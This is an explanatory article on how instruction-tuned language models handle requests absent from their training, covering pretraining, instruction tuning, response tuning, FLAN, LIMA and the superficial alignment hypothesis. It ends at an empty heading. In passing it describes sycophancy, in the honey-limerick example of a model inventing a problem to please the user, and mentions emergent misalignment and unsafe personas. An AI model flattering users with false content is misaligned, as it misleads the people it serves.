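# How instruction-tuned language models respond to requests they were not trained on

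## What an instruction-tuned model is and what makes a request new to it

An instruction-tuned language model is a text-predicting neural network that its developers have trained further on instructions paired with good responses. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all had this training, among other kinds. The set of pairs is finite, with a few million in one well-documented recent model, and people make requests that aren't in it, such as a wedding speech in the style of a tax form or a fix for a program written yesterday. The model usually still gives a sensible answer in the same helpful manner it uses for familiar requests, but sometimes it gives a wrong answer in that manner.

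### From predicting text to answering requests

Training starts with pretraining. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. To generate text, software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

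*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full recipe for a 16-billion-parameter model. The model was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science, and its loss fell to about 1.7. At that loss, it typically assigned a probability of roughly 18% to the correct next token, out of a vocabulary of nearly 129,000.

A model needs more than a sense of style to predict text at this level. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Continuing it correctly requires the procedure for long multiplication. To continue a forum argument, the model needs some representation of the people arguing, including their aims and ways of writing.

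Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Given a question, it may produce a series of related questions instead of an answer, as Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, because the training objective rewards likely text and questions often appear in lists with other questions.

The chat format narrows the range of likely continuations. Software lays out the conversation as a single document, with a marker at the start of each turn, and the model continues from where the assistant's turn begins. This format alone makes a base model a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a method from 2021 that placed fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful assistant, before the user's request. Post-training, meaning all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, changes the parameters so that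 the model behaves this way without the samples.

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model is trained on demonstrations. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, so the model is trained to produce responses but not users' questions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used this loss when it reran the later training stages of the open model OLMo 2.

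Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. In the older method, which Hanada sets out, developers first train a separate reward model r to minimise −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where x is the prompt, y the preferred response, y′ the rejected one and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so human raters need not agree on an absolute scale. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward. Direct preference optimisation, which the developers of Instella-MoE used, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

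The last common stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a program checks each, and training makes the successful ones more probable relative to the others. The program might compare a final number with a known answer, or count the words in a reply that has a word limit. As of late 2026, such checks are used well beyond school mathematics. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) drew its prompts from fourteen environments, including ones for tool use, code generation, instruction following, reasoning and formatting.

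The amounts of material at each stage of Instella-MoE differ enormously.

| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, mathematics, code, science | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected mathematics, code, science, reasoning and instruction data | About 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, then a mix weighted towards mathematics and code | About 214 billion tokens |
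| Demonstrations | Example conversations | About 2.9 million |
| Preference training | Pairs of a stronger and a weaker response | 150,000 pairs |
| Checkable rewards | Prompts with constraints that a program can verify | 29,800 prompts |

A final step merged the gains from the reward stage back into the earlier model. About 660,000 of the demonstrations come from mathematics, science and competitive programming collections.

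In this recipe, the pretraining and mid-training mixtures each include a corpus in the style of instruction data, which complicates the claim that a model "was not trained on" a request. A base model of 2026 has already been trained on many instructions with responses, mixed in with other text. A kind of request that is missing from post-training can therefore still be common in the earlier training data.

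### Persona and skill

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". They measure it by the persona rate, the share of a model's responses in one domain that show the pattern, as judged by a second language model. The Assistant is the persona a post-trained model adopts unless prompted to adopt another, and researchers have looked for it inside the network as well as in the model's answers. A skill is the ability to do some kind of task correctly, such as multiplying, rhyming or finding a bug.

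Personas and skills are likely to carry over differently, because a model can express a persona in almost any answer. If it learns to flatter users when answering questions about tax law, it can also flatter them when answering questions about beekeeping. This is why Mukherjee and colleagues could train models on unsafe medical advice and then look for unsafe advice about do-it-yourself repairs. A skill, however, requires knowledge or abilities that the model may lack. Training on polite answers about cookery may well make a model's answers about Basque grammar polite, but it doesn't teach the model Basque grammar.

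Marks and colleagues similarly distinguish between what an assistant's answer is meant to do and how well the underlying network can do it. Their examples are the familiar mistakes of saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". These answers have the form of a helpful expert's reply, but the network could not do the small computation involved. Conversely, a base model can finish a worked multiplication but respond to a direct question with more questions. A confident answer in the assistant's character is therefore weak evidence that the model has the skill to answer correctly.

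Persona and skill overlap somewhat. Honesty seems to be part of a model's persona, but it also depends on skill, because a model can only admit uncertainty accurately if it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### A request about honey

Suppose a beekeeper types: "My three hives gave 10, 12 and 50 kg of honey. In a limerick, tell me why the average misleads me."

The total is 72 kg, so the mean is 24. The median, the middle value, is 12. Two of the hives gave half the mean or less and the third gave more than double, so 24 describes none of them. A satisfactory answer could run:

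> Two hives gave you ten and a dozen,
> Then fifty came in from their cousin.
> The mean, twenty-four,
> Is double or more
> What you get where the small ones are buzzin'.

The request can be divided into parts. Almost none of them is unusual on its own, and training likely included examples from which a model could have learned each one.

| Part | What a good answer needs | Where a model could have learned it |
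|---|---|---|
| Verse form | Five lines rhyming AABBA, in a limerick's rhythm | Limericks, and writing about verse, in pretraining text |
| Arithmetic | A mean of 24 and a median of 12 | Worked problems in pretraining and mid-training; demonstrations; rewards for correct final numbers |
| Explanation | One large harvest pulls the mean above what most hives gave | Textbooks and forum answers in pretraining; demonstrations |
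| Tone | Light, brief, addressed to the beekeeper | Demonstrations and preference pairs, with humorous writing from pretraining to draw on |
| Honesty | True figures, and no assent to a false premise | Demonstrations and preference pairs; corrections and fact-checks in pretraining text |

The last row is easy to miss because the beekeeper happens to be right. If the hives had given 23, 24 and 25 kg, the mean would still be 24 and would not be misleading. A model that did the arithmetic correctly might then write an honest limerick that said so, contrary to the wording of the request, or a sycophantic one that invented a problem.

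The entries in the right-hand column are plausible guesses. Measuring how much pretraining and post-training each contribute requires experiments that change one and hold the other fixed. The table also leaves out the part that is hardest to attribute to either stage, which is combining the elements it lists. The limerick has to explain the statistics in verse, and "twenty-four" has to appear where it rhymes with something. A model's training data could include many examples of every row in the table without including a single limerick about a skewed mean.

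### Degrees of newness

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, gives a formal way to describe how a request differs from the training data. It represents a dataset by the joint probability of inputs x and outputs y, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). The honey request is mostly a change in p(x), which statisticians call covariate shift, because that kind of input was rare or absent in the training data but the standard for a good answer to a given input stays the same. The paper also defines separate distributions for pretraining and fine-tuning. A request can be far outside the fine-tuning examples but well within the pretraining text, so "out-of-distribution" means little unless we specify which data the request differs from and in what respect.

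For an instruction-tuned model the respects that matter most are these:

- New wording: the training examples include "Explain why an average can mislead", and the beekeeper writes "Why is 24 a daft number for my hives?" The task and its content are familiar.
- New content: the examples explain skewed averages with salaries or house prices, and the request concerns honey. Hupkes and colleagues file this under generalisation across domains, as when a classifier trained on reviews of existing products meets reviews of a product that did not exist at training time.
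- New combination of demands: limericks appear in the examples and so do explanations of the mean, but never in one request. The formal relative is compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine learned elements systematically so that new inputs built from them get correct outputs.
- New task type: nothing in post-training asks for verse at all. Researchers create this situation on purpose by leaving a whole type of task out of training and testing on it afterwards.
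- New language or format: the examples are in English prose, and the beekeeper writes in Welsh or wants the answer as a spreadsheet formula. Multilingual BERT, a model from before the chat era, gave an early warning that such transfer is uneven. Hupkes and colleagues report that after fine-tuning on English labels it did well across scripts and showed systematic weaknesses between languages with different word order, such as English and Japanese.
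- New setting: instead of chatting, the model has access to the beekeeper's harvest records and email account. It must open the right file, compute the figures and decide whether to send anything. An early mistake now changes what the model meets next, which does not happen in a single reply.

This ordering is rough. A model that can handle a new language may still fail when the wording of a request changes slightly, and a single request is often new in several ways at once. What counts as new also depends on the model. Using tools was new to the early instruction-tuned models, but a model trained with a recipe like the one in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* has been trained to use them, so only the particular tool may be unfamiliar.

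Showing that something is new to a model is harder than defining what "new" means. Hupkes and colleagues note that the training data of large models is often private. In a classic test of word formation, the experimenter invents a word and asks for its plural. If a language model's training data is private, nobody outside the developer can be sure that the invented word was absent from it. Researchers can search training data that has been released, but they still have to decide how close a training example must be before an answer stops counting as new.

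### Two senses of "emergent"

Writers on language models use "emergent" for two different ideas. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) uses it for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", meaning that no one trained it directly. The other, better-known use describes abilities that appear abruptly as models grow.

The debate over whether language models gain abilities abruptly as they grow took place mostly in 2022 and 2023. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until they reached 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language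 Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. If each token of an answer is right with probability p, an exact answer of L tokens has a probability of roughly p^L, so a steady rise in p from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the score on a five-token answer from 3% to 59%. Over 92% of the claimed cases on one large benchmark came from two all-or-nothing measures. Scoring does not explain every jump, however. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs differing only in their random starting point can split into successes and failures, even under continuous measures, while the chance of success changes gradually with model size. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that small models acquired abilities abruptly and at unpredictable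 points in training, though the larger ones among them did so earlier on average.

An ability can be emergent in one sense and not the other. If a model suddenly starts adding three-digit numbers correctly after long practice on addition problems, the ability is abrupt, but its developers trained for it. The honey limerick came from a model whose post-training never combined verse with statistics, so it is emergent in the 2021 sense even if the quality of such limericks improved smoothly with model size. "Emergent misalignment", the name for broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example, also uses the word in the 2021 sense.

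## How following instructions carries over to tasks left out of training

In 2021, researchers began running large experiments that left whole types of task out of instruction tuning. The models they tested are long out of date, but developers still rely on the main finding that training a model to follow some instructions makes it better at following others.

### The founding experiments

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested FLAN (Finetuned Language Net) on types of task left out of its instruction tuning. They took a base model with 137 billion parameters and sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn an example into an instruction, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". To test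 each cluster, they tuned a separate model on the other clusters, leaving out any that were closely related to the one being tested. For example, when they tested natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they also left out paraphrase detection.

FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in its prompt. Results on French-to-English translation suggest where such gains came from. FLAN's base model scored 7.2 without examples on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, and 34.7 with five example translations in the prompt. FLAN scored 35.5 without any examples, even though its instruction tuning for this test included no translation. The base model could therefore already translate French, but it rarely did so without examples in the prompt. On English-to-Romanian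 translation, FLAN scored 16.7 without examples, below the base model's 22.9 with five.

Instruction tuning helped little when a task already looked like text prediction. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, most of which involve finishing a sentence or paragraph.

Wei and colleagues also varied the training data. Performance on held-out clusters rose as they increased the number of training clusters from one to seven and had not levelled off by then, though adding sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Extra datasets within each cluster also helped, but using ten templates per dataset was hardly better than using one. The average score over four held-out clusters was 55.2 when the model was trained with natural instructions. It fell to about 47 when the training examples had only the name of the task and dataset in place of instructions,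 and to 37.3 when they had only inputs and outputs.

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered performance on held-out tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised it substantially in models with 68 billion or more. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's whole capacity. The size threshold has not held as a general rule, because by 2024 researchers were getting broad instruction following from models with 7 billion and even 2 billion parameters.

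*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) had already introduced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that was smaller than FLAN's larger versions and also learned from existing datasets rewritten as prompts. T0 often outperformed much larger models. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) reports that these were up to 16 times its size on standard datasets and up to six times its size on part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Unlike FLAN's experiments, T0's showed that using many differently worded prompts was important. Wei and colleagues suspected that very large models do not easily overfit to a single task. If so, T0, with less than a tenth of FLAN's parameters, may have needed the variety more.

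*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to more than 1,600 tasks with written instructions, enough for researchers to hold out many whole tasks and still train on hundreds.

FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions all used tasks that researchers had set. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used prompts that people had submitted to OpenAI. The company produced InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning from human preferences. Human raters found InstructGPT's outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's and found that they followed explicit constraints more reliably. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in languages other than English and some about computer code, although both were rare in its tuning data. This is weaker evidence than FLAN's because the tuning data contained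 some examples of both, but it comes from the kinds of request that people make in practice.

### Why so little training is enough

Instruction tuning is brief compared with pretraining. FLAN's took less than 2% as many steps, and by 2023 other researchers had good results from only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. Such results encouraged the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets its knowledge and skills from pretraining and learns mostly a style of answering from post-training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the training they could remove before a model stopped following instructions.

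The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo. Each altered version was compared with an ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model, trained on 1,030 pairs. A separate language model judged which of the two answers was better, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7% of the time.

Ordinary instruction tuning minimises −log p(response | instruction). Response tuning replaces the instruction with an empty string and minimises −log p(response). The model is trained on a thousand good responses without their instructions, so this training cannot teach it which response belongs to which instruction. The response-tuned models still won about 43% of comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the training responses revealed their instructions by restating them. Slightly under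 10% did, and removing the restatements barely changed the win rate.

Their explanation is that a base model already connects instructions with suitable responses, but gives all such responses too little probability to generate them. They tested this by pairing each instruction with its own response and with the response to a randomly chosen other instruction, and checking whether

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction).

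Instruction tuning did not improve how either model ranked responses on this test, where chance is 50%. The base version of Llama 2 gave the higher probability to the response that belonged to the instruction in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how this could work. Suppose the prompt is a request for a tiramisu recipe. The base model gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a list of further recipe requests, 10⁻⁵⁰ to a good tiramisu recipe and 10⁻⁷⁰ to a good answer about the names of US states, so it produces the list. Now suppose response tuning makes everything that reads like a helpful answer 10⁴⁰ times more probable. The recipe rises to 10⁻¹⁰ and the answer about states to 10⁻³⁰, which makes the recipe the most probable of the three. Tuning raised both answers by the same factor, so the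 recipe beats the answer about states only because the base model already ranked it higher.

The ranking test is easy because a recipe and an essay on state names differ in almost every word. It does not show that a base model ranks a correct answer above a subtly wrong one. It also compares raw probabilities, which fall with every extra token, so some misses may have occurred because the correct response was longer than the irrelevant one.

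**Training on a single task.** If response tuning works by making good answers in general more likely, training on an unsuitable kind of answer should fail. Hewitt and colleagues trained each model on a single task, such as writing a poem from its title, and then gave it the same general requests as before.

| Training | Examples | Llama 2 win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
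| Responses without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on each task except chess produced a model that sometimes followed general instructions. These models did not turn everything into poems or recipes, though traces of the training remained. When the recipe model explained how US states got their names, it began with a hyphen, as its recipes had. The mathematics model answered mathematical questions in the style of its training data and most other questions normally, but it often ended its answers with the four hash signs and a number that marked the final answer in training. The chess model answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect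 this is partly because chess games open in so few ways, which makes the first moves extremely predictable.

**Three hand-written rules.** Their last experiment trained nothing. At each step they multiplied the base model's probability for each token w by a second probability that came from simple rules, and rescaled the results to add up to one:

p(w | text so far) = p_base(w | text so far) × p_rules(w | text so far) / Z.

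Each rule adds to or subtracts from the scores of tokens. The scores work as exponents, so adding 4 to a token's score makes it about 55 times more likely relative to the others. The first rule steadily raises the probability of ending the response as the response gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers the scores of the angle bracket that appears in the chat format and of words such as "I" and "should", which the base model often used to begin a mistaken refusal. The third lowers the score of any token that has already appeared in the response.

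With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after training on poems or mathematics. Removing the first, second or third rule cut this to 10.4%, 16.3% or 14.3%, respectively. None of the rules depends on the content of the instruction, so the relevance of the answers must have come from the base model. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, but the standard was modest. The comparisons were against a small, lightly tuned model, and Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of the three sample answers they printed, an explanation of kickball, really good.

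OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining, behaved much like Llama 2. The same experiments would be harder to interpret on 2026 base models, because they have usually been trained on instruction data already.

FLAN performed much worse when trained without instructions, which seems to conflict with these results, but its experiment removed only the instructions. The training data still paired inputs with outputs, such as an English sentence with its French translation, so the model was trained to infer the task from the input. Response tuning removes the inputs too, so the model gets no such training. The tests also differed, since many of FLAN's required one exact answer, while Hewitt and colleagues' judge compared open-ended replies.

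An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently developed response tuning, which trains a model on responses without the instructions. They tried it on four newer models with three sets of responses. Human raters judged replies to 805 instructions and accepted, on average over the three sets, 84% from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 90% from the 9-billion version. These models won 38% and 40% of direct comparisons with their instruction-tuned versions, respectively.

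An and colleagues also tested models on a benchmark that splits each request into separate requirements. Llama 3.1 met 69% of them after response tuning, which leaves out the instructions, and 77% after instruction tuning. One request asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The response-tuned model gave the right sort of answer on the right topic, but it put the brackets before the questions and used commas. Training on instructions paired with responses seems to improve attention to such details.

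They then added refusals to the training responses, again without the requests that prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with responses. The refusals explained which safety rule applied, so they described what to refuse, but the models still had to recognise an unsafe request without having seen one labelled as such in this training.

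### Implicit in-context learning

A rival explanation starts from in-context learning, the ability of a base model to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues proposed in 2024 that instruction tuning lets a model use this ability without the examples. On their account, an instruction such as "translate into French" triggers the same process that example translations would trigger.

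If instruction tuning only gives access to in-context learning, an instruction-tuned model should succeed and fail on the same tasks as its base model does when given examples in the prompt. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested this prediction in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They tuned 90 models, mostly by training versions of Llama 2 on 37 of FLAN's tasks, and found that the two sets of scores were significantly correlated. The scores were closest on tasks from BIG-Bench, which were unlike anything in the tuning data, and the tuned models solved none of these tasks that the base models could not solve with examples. On tasks closer to the tuning data, the tuned models had an advantage, which shrank as the tasks became less related to that data.

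Bigoulaeva and colleagues trained models to write their own examples of a task before answering. Base models could use these examples, so the tuned models had evidently identified the task correctly from the instruction alone. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that a tuned model relies on such examples when it answers.

Both explanations predict the correlation, so it cannot be used to choose between them. A base model that is good at French will translate well both when it is prompted with examples and when instruction tuning has made a translation the likely reply. This does not establish whether the same internal process is at work in both cases.

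A better test would apply response tuning, or the three rules, to tasks that a base model solves only with examples. If the altered model then solved them from an instruction alone, making answers more likely would be enough, and we would not need to suppose that tuning had installed a trigger. If only full instruction tuning worked, the in-context account would gain support. Researchers could also find the parts of the network that a base model uses to infer a task from examples and disable them in the tuned model. If Lu and colleagues are right, the tuned model should then lose much of its ability to follow plain instructions as well.

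The two accounts agree that instruction tuning mainly gives models access to skills they learned in pretraining. The evidence comes from supervised tuning of fairly small models, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer a general limit on what language models can do from this evidence, but their experiments did not include the long reinforcement learning that developers now use, so they cannot show that the limit applies to current models.

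### Where instruction following fails to carry over

Tests of instruction following often use the same kinds of program-checked constraints that developers now reward models for satisfying in training, so a high score on a familiar test may reflect practice with its particular constraints. The IFBench benchmark is meant to avoid this by using output constraints that models were not trained on.

A model can also do what an instruction asks and get the content wrong. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe particular aspects of a recorded voice, such as its emotion or accent. MOSS-Audio followed the instruction 83% of the time, the highest rate of any model they tested, but in a related test, judges found a high level of unsupported claims in a third of its descriptions. Another model,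 MERaLiON, made far fewer unsupported claims but followed the instruction only 28% of the time.

A harder test is to ask for something that conflicts with the usual form of a task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models of five sizes familiar questions with unusual instructions: choose a wrong option, report the opposite of a review's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a sum. For questions that a model had answered correctly under normal instructions, they counted how often it still gave the normal answer under the unusual ones. The table shows this rate for one dataset of each kind, averaged over three wordings.

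| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions: accuracy under normal instructions | Reading questions: ignored "choose a wrong option" | Film reviews: ignored "give the opposite" | Arithmetic: ignored "double it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70% | 96% | 94% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 81% | 98% | 84% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 81% | 37% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 4% | 9% | 18% |

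The small models were good at the reading questions and almost never changed their answers. Random guessing among four options would be correct only 25% of the time, so a rate of 96% means that they were doing the usual task instead of following the instruction. The largest model nearly always complied on reading questions, but it ignored the doubling instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. The smallest model's 61% on arithmetic means little because it could solve only about 16 of the 180 problems.

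The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal for mid-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have followed some wordings nearly always and others hardly ever. Farajidizaji and Raina also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and, for the reading questions and reviews, took the answer from the first token. A model allowed to reason first might do better, because it could work out the right answer and then avoid it.

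In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more varied training would fix such failures in specialised models that classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. These models receive the network as a series of learned numerical vectors alongside a written instruction. The researchers changed the instruction in four ways: they rephrased it, replaced the category names, asked for the least likely category, or substituted an irrelevant sentence about ducks planning a concert. They then gave two models extra tuning on rephrased instructions and new category names, and tested them on all four changes.

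The extra tuning worked for the changes it covered. On one set of papers, the model LLaGA's accuracy with new category names rose from 6% to 91%. But when asked for the least likely category, it avoided the usual answer only 1.7% of the time before the extra tuning and 1.1% after. It also still responded to the prompt about ducks by classifying papers. The other model, GraphGPT, was more flexible at first, but after the tuning its success at avoiding the usual answer fell from 48% to 28%, averaged over three datasets.

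This result differs from the experiment with poems, where narrow training left a model able to follow quite different instructions, probably because the new prompts here were more like the training prompts. A request for a recipe looks nothing like a request for a poem, but the sentence about ducks came with the same kind of network data and the same list of categories as in training, and only the words between them had changed. Hewitt and colleagues' mathematics model similarly kept its trained style for questions that looked like its training data. A narrowly trained model may therefore be more likely to ignore an instruction when the rest of the prompt looks familiar than when the whole request is new.

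## What pretraining supplies and what post-training adds

Response tuning and the hand-written rules showed that a base model needs very little change before it follows many instructions. They did not measure how much of an assistant's skill comes from pretraining, because a judge of open-ended answers may prefer a fluent but wrong answer. An assistant can use a skill from pretraining on requests that post-training never covered, while its performance on a skill built in post-training should depend much more on which problems the developers chose.

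### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its usual wording: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". If post-training only has to teach a format for talking to people, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and responses. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were written in a single style.

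Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the assistants of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers also checked 20 prompts in formats unlike any in the training set, and judged 45% of the answers excellent and 20% failures. On 50 ordinary test prompts, they judged 50% excellent and 12% failures, though the samples are too small to rule out a sizable difference.

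In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of post-training token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer a prompt, then gave the base version the same prompt and the answer up to each position. The base model's most probable next token matched the chat model's choice at 77.7% of positions, and that choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The two models disagreed mostly over words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and more often near the start of an answer.

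If post-training changes so little, a prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that described a good assistant and included three sample exchanges. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its instruction-tuned version, while the smallest Llama 2 base model scored slightly below its chat version. The researchers still expected models to need tuning for mathematics, programming and interactive agents.

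The token counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had begun. A few early tokens can determine the rest of an answer. For example, a base model is unlikely to produce a list of further questions after the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

A different weakness of preference ratings is that they can favor the less accurate model. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked answers from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the second solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the first copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%.

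Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. Accuracy P roughly followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. After 100 examples the models' formatting improved little, but their reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept decreasing up to the largest training set. In a separate experiment, they taught models about news events that happened after pretraining and found that models trained on multi-step questions used the new facts better.

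A thousand general examples therefore do not bring out everything a base model can do. But the rising curve could reflect either of two changes, because accuracy on a single attempt rises both when a model acquires a way of reasoning it lacked and when it goes from solving a problem once in twenty attempts to solving it nearly every time.

### Counting the missing information

Part of the disagreement came from the wording of the hypothesis, which left "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

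C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : expected score of P ≥ δ }.

The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : expected score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }.

The information the model contains about the task is the difference C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ). A program that solves school mathematics problems without a pretrained model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If it could call a good base model, it might need only a short prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks of practical interest have short programs once a pretrained model is available.

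No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, but any program that works gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways: putting a prompt in front of the input, storing examples and training the model on them, and storing a small set of extra weights. They compressed prompts and examples with the model itself, so text that the model already predicted well took few bits. A program's length was the size of its Python script plus its stored data, not counting standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and extra weights among the longest.

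The base version of Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of GSM8K problems with a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte. No base model in the study had passed 30% with a bare prompt. A prompting script alone takes up about 3,700 bits, so most of that half kilobyte was probably code. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger programs scored hardly any higher. This fits the finding that performance keeps rising with more examples, since reaching a higher score can require far more information than reaching a lower one.

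They then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. A randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B never exceeded 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they tried. The base version reached 67.6% with a program of about 625 kilobytes, and needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on a test of verifiable instructions. The base version of the smaller SmolLM3 needed over 6 gigabytes, about the size of all its weights, to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte brought almost no further benefit to either model, and SmolLM3's best score was 82.8%. By this measure, post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach the good scores that pretraining makes possible.

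Several things complicate that conclusion. The lengths are upper bounds, so programs shorter than the gigabytes reported may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also could not estimate C(T, δ) without a model, so they measured only how much information a model still lacked, not how much it contained. Both models' post-training included data made for these two tests. The base checkpoints also seem to predate mid-training, which added 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3. If so, the measured effects of post-training include those of mid-training.

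The measure also ignores how long a program runs. The rules of Go fit into a few kilobytes, and a short program can use them to play against itself until it is very strong. Most of that skill comes from the practice. Similarly, a short program that trains a language model on problems and checks its answers could produce abilities that the model did not have in any useful sense before. To tell whether training created an ability or brought out an existing one, we need to ask what the model could do beforehand with a realistic amount of computation.

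### Reweighting what the model can already do

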